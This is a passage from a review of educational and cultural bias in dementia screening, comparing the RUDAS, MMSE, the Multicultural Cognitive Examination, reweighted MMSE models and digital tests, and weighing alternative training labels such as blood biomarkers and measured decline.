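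Studies disagree on whether RUDAS scores are less closely related to schooling than MMSE scores are. In *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Polish Version* (Piotrowska-Matyszczak, Furman and colleagues, 2025), RUDAS scores correlated with years of schooling almost as strongly (0.29) as MMSE scores did (0.33). The paper also reviews *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Goudsmit, van Campen and colleagues, 2018), a study of 152 patients of non-European origin in which schooling and illiteracy were related to MMSE scores but not to RUDAS scores.

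In *Culturally and linguistically diverse patients in an Italian memory clinic*, Cova, Maestri and colleagues (2026) found that migrants' scores at a Milan clinic rose with education on the MMSE (a correlation of 0.36) and the MoCA (0.47), but they found no significant association for the RUDAS. Only 42 patients took the RUDAS, and in a group that small a correlation must reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed an association as strong as the one in Poland.

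*Validation of the Rowlands Universal Dementia Assessment Scale (RUDAS)* reports that in Ethiopia, each extra year of school was associated with 0.31 more points on the RUDAS, after adjustment for dementia diagnosis. At that rate, someone with 12 years of school would score almost four points higher than someone with the same diagnosis and no schooling. The effect is at least as large as the 0.21 MMSE points per year in the American OASIS-1 data, though the populations are very different.

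A Peruvian study gives the clearest evidence that healthy people with little schooling can score low on the RUDAS. In *Educational Disparities and Lower Cognitive Performance on MMSE and RUDAS*, Brown, Bustamante‐Paytan and colleagues (2025) compared 90 people who averaged 4.1 years of school with 90 who averaged 15.1. They matched the groups for age and sex, and everyone had a Clinical Dementia Rating of zero. The groups managed daily activities about equally well, and a neuroradiologist saw similar amounts of brain shrinkage in their scans, but the group with less schooling scored lower on both the MMSE and the RUDAS. Disease is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, although visual ratings of scans can miss subtle damage.

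In *The modified Rowland Universal Dementia Assessment Scale for dementia screening*, Custodio, Soto-Añari and colleagues (2025) note that limited schooling may affect performance on the cube, hand-movement and street-crossing items. People from villages without modern street crossings may also have little experience of the situation in the street-crossing question. The researchers replaced the cube with simpler figures and the street-crossing question with two others, one of them about the difference between a lie and a mistake.

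The changes did not improve accuracy. Among 197 people in Lima, the AUC for dementia was 0.95 with the original test and 0.94 with the new one. More than three quarters of the patients with Alzheimer's disease got full marks for the new figures, while less than half did for the cube. An easier drawing can therefore be fairer to healthy people but worse at detecting illness. The participants averaged 14 years of school, so the researchers still have to test whether the changes help people with little schooling.

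Even without these changes, the RUDAS can work for people who can't read. In *Validation of the RUDAS for the Identification of Dementia*, which covered 187 illiterate people in Lima, a cutoff of 23 separated MCI from normal cognition with 89% sensitivity and 93% specificity. The same cutoff for Peruvians with more schooling is 24, according to *Prevalence of Neurocognitive Disorders in the Elderly Quechua Population Using the Q-RUDAS*. The dementia cutoffs are 19 for illiterate people and 21 for those with more schooling. These gaps are smaller than the three-point gap between the MMSE cutoffs for illiterate and highly schooled people in southern Brazil, which suggests that the RUDAS reduces the effect of schooling without removing it.

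The Multicultural Cognitive Examination extends the RUDAS with more tests of memory, word-finding and drawing. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Multicultural Cognitive Examination (MCE)* (Kjaergaard, Delgado-Álvarez and colleagues, 2026) combined data from 1,449 people in 11 countries, more than half of whom had immigrant backgrounds. Education and age affected scores, but immigrant status did not. The AUC was 0.95 for dementia and 0.84 for MCI. This is the largest of these studies, and its results fit the general pattern that the redesigned tests reduce language and cultural bias more reliably than education bias.

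### Reweighting the MMSE for each schooling group

One approach is to keep the MMSE but change how much each part counts. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this with 812 people in China in *Reducing Educational Bias in Cognitive Assessment via Dynamic Support Vector Machine Weighting*. They divided the MMSE into 11 parts and trained a separate model for each of four groups with different amounts of schooling. The models were support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes.

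The researchers then removed one part at a time, retrained the model and measured the change in accuracy:

change = accuracy without the part − accuracy with all 11 parts

Among people with no schooling, removing the questions about place lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, more than removing any other part did. Among people with a university education, removing them raised accuracy by 3 points.

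Next, the researchers gave each part a weight of 1, 2 or 3 for each group. To get a person's new score, they multiplied the person's points on each part by that part's weight and added the results. A score below the group's threshold counts as impaired.

| Schooling | People | Accuracy, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | P value for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 78.8% → 86.1% | 24% → 13% | .06 |
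| Primary | 105 | 85.7% → 88.2% | 15% → 12% | .03 |
| Secondary | 364 | 69.8% → 69.8% | 31% → 31% | .46 |
| University | 235 | 71.5% → 73.6% | 29% → 28% | .18 |

The gain among people with no schooling would be valuable if real, but it falls just short of statistical significance. The result for the primary school group is harder to believe, even though its P value is lower. A gain of 2.45 percentage points is two or three people out of 105. If reweighting had corrected three people's results and made nobody's worse, a standard paired test would give a P value of .25, not .03. Liu and colleagues don't say which test they used.

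Other figures in the paper conflict. The gain for the primary school group is 3.12 points in the abstract and 2.45 in the results. The starting accuracy for people with no schooling is 78.83% in one table and 79.83% in another. According to the text, following commands had the highest weight for university graduates, but it has the lowest in the table. The questions about place have the highest weight in all four groups, even though removing them made the models more accurate for people with secondary or university education.

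The choice of participants could also explain some of the accuracy. The impaired people were patients of a hospital rehabilitation department, while the healthy people lived in the community and had not sought help for cognitive problems. A newly admitted patient may not know which floor they are on, even if their memory is good. The model may therefore have learned partly to recognise hospital patients, which could explain why the questions about place mattered so much. The groups' average ages were only 57 to 59, so the results may not apply to older people.

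The researchers also seem to have chosen the weights using the same people on whom they measured the improvement. They report an accuracy of 82.5% in a check on 314 other people, but only in the discussion section, and without saying who these people were or how they were diagnosed. This accuracy is higher than the 75% average across the original groups, although models usually do worse on new data. A different mix of schooling could explain the difference. Accuracy for people with no schooling was 88.89%, or eight ninths, so there may have been as few as nine of them.

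Even if the figures are right, reweighting didn't make the groups' error rates more equal. The separate models were already more accurate for people with no schooling than for those with secondary education, and with reweighting the gap grew from 9 percentage points to 16. Liu and colleagues also list a different MMSE cutoff for each group, from 17 for people with no schooling to 23 for university graduates. They don't report how accurate those cutoffs were, so it is unclear whether reweighting is better than simply adjusting the cutoff.

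### Digital tests scored by algorithm

Computers can record how a person does a task as well as whether they succeed. In the Digital Clock and Recall, a person repeats three words, draws a clock from memory, copies another clock and then recalls the words. Software measures features such as drawing speed and efficiency. The clocks are worth up to two points and the recalled words up to three.

*Digital Clock and Recall is superior to the Mini-Mental State Examination* (Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues, 2024) compared the two tests in 706 Americans. The researchers' first listed affiliation is Linus Health, the company that developed the digital test.

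| | Digital Clock and Recall | MMSE |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for impairment | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 57% |
| Specificity | 61% | 69% |
| Typical time | 2.5 minutes | 6 minutes |

The digital test detected more of the impaired people but also wrongly flagged more of the healthy ones (39% compared with 31%). Neither test was very accurate, partly because many of the impairments were mild.

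Education affected scores on both the MMSE and the digital test, and the researchers found no difference in the size of the effect. After adjustment for age, sex, race, education and impairment, the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic participants was larger on the MMSE by 0.44 on a common scale (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.75). In a separate analysis with the same adjustments, neither test showed a significant gap by ethnicity, and only the digital test showed a significant gap by race. The evidence supports a smaller ethnicity gap on the digital test than on the MMSE, but not the paper's broader conclusion that the digital test has less demographic bias.

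The researchers' definition of impairment may hide some bias. They based it on a word-list test, a questionnaire about daily activities and a test that involves alternating between numbers and letters. They adjusted the two cognitive tests for age but not for schooling, so they may have counted some healthy people with little schooling as impaired.

The participants averaged 15.4 years of school and had English as their primary language, so the study provides little evidence about people with very little schooling or those tested in a second language. Clock drawing is a questionable choice for both groups. In Hong Kong, two of the three MoCA tasks that worked differently for people without schooling were parts of the clock drawing. A Dutch guideline, Richtlijnendatabase's *Dementie en lichte cognitieve stoornissen (Mild Cognitive Impairment, MCI)* (2024), advises caution with clock drawing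 when screening people with a migration background.

Another digital test avoids clocks and words. Urian, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Early cognitive screening for individuals on the dementia continuum*, used machine learning to choose its two tasks from a set of twelve. In one, people memorise the positions of numbers on a screen, and in the other they judge whether two groups of shapes match. The company Creyos owns all twelve tasks and is one of the researchers' affiliations.

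Among 9,350 people from the general population, the test flagged those with and without post-secondary education at about the same rate. This is promising, but the group without post-secondary education combines people who finished high school with any who left much earlier. The median age was 45, and only 410 people were 70 or older. The test also flagged all 14 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 2 of 14 matched healthy people. With so few people, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%.

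Digital tests can also introduce a new bias, because a person who rarely uses a computer may respond slowly on an unfamiliar device. *Lifestyle interventions on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* cites a review which found that limited digital literacy makes older people less likely to take part in electronic health programmes. A validation study can't measure how often a test misclassifies people who don't take part.

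### Training on a different label

An estimate of ability adjusted for differential item functioning (DIF) can replace the raw test score. This could change the labels considerably where a translation has made a few questions harder. Adjusting for schooling might change them little, since Jones and Gallo attributed very little of the American education gap to biased questions. The method needs the answer to every question, not just the total score, and it does not remove bias that all the questions share.

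Biological measurements don't depend on reading or arithmetic. In *Combining plasma p-tau217 and cross-cultural cognitive tests to identify Alzheimer's Disease*, Kjaergaard, Simonsen and colleagues (2025) measured p-tau217, a blood protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, in 201 memory clinic patients from 42 countries. The Multicultural Cognitive Examination alone identified Alzheimer's disease with an AUC of about 0.80. Adding the blood test raised the AUC to between 0.91 and 0.93.

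That study used the protein as an input, and its main label was still a clinical diagnosis. The results show that the blood test adds information, but they don't show whether a model trained to predict the protein would make fewer mistakes about people with little schooling.

A biological label also doesn't show whether someone is impaired, because people can have the proteins of Alzheimer's disease without being impaired, or be impaired for another reason. In the data that Jannati and colleagues used, scans found raised amyloid in 23% of unimpaired people and 36% of impaired people. A model that reproduced an amyloid label perfectly would therefore flag 23% of the unimpaired people and miss 64% of the impaired ones. Such a label would be better suited to finding candidates for an amyloid drug than to detecting dementia of any kind.

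A third option is to label people by how far they have declined from their own earlier score, as in the 2021 speech competition. This cancels out any constant handicap from poor schooling, but not the random errors in the two scores. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and about 8% of people whose ability hasn't changed would appear to lose three points or more. In the Bangkok study, 25 people took the MoCA-Basic twice about two months apart, and their scores differed by 1.24 points on average, even though few of them can have declined much in that time.

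The handicap may also change between tests. Someone who has never taken a test may gain more from practice than a university graduate, and that gain would hide some of the first person's decline. Researchers have to wait months or years for a second score, and people who are already ill at the first visit have no healthy score for comparison.

In the Informant Questionnaire on Cognitive Decline in the Elderly (IQCODE), someone who knows the patient well, such as a relative, compares the patient's present abilities with those of ten years earlier. The Dutch guideline suggests using it with the RUDAS for patients with a migration background. The patient needs no schooling, but the informant must have known them long enough and have reliable judgement.

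Collecting biomarkers or repeated assessments for everyone in a large dataset would be expensive, so developers could collect them for a small sample and use transfer learning, as researchers did with the American survey. The sample would need to include enough people with little schooling, both healthy and ill.
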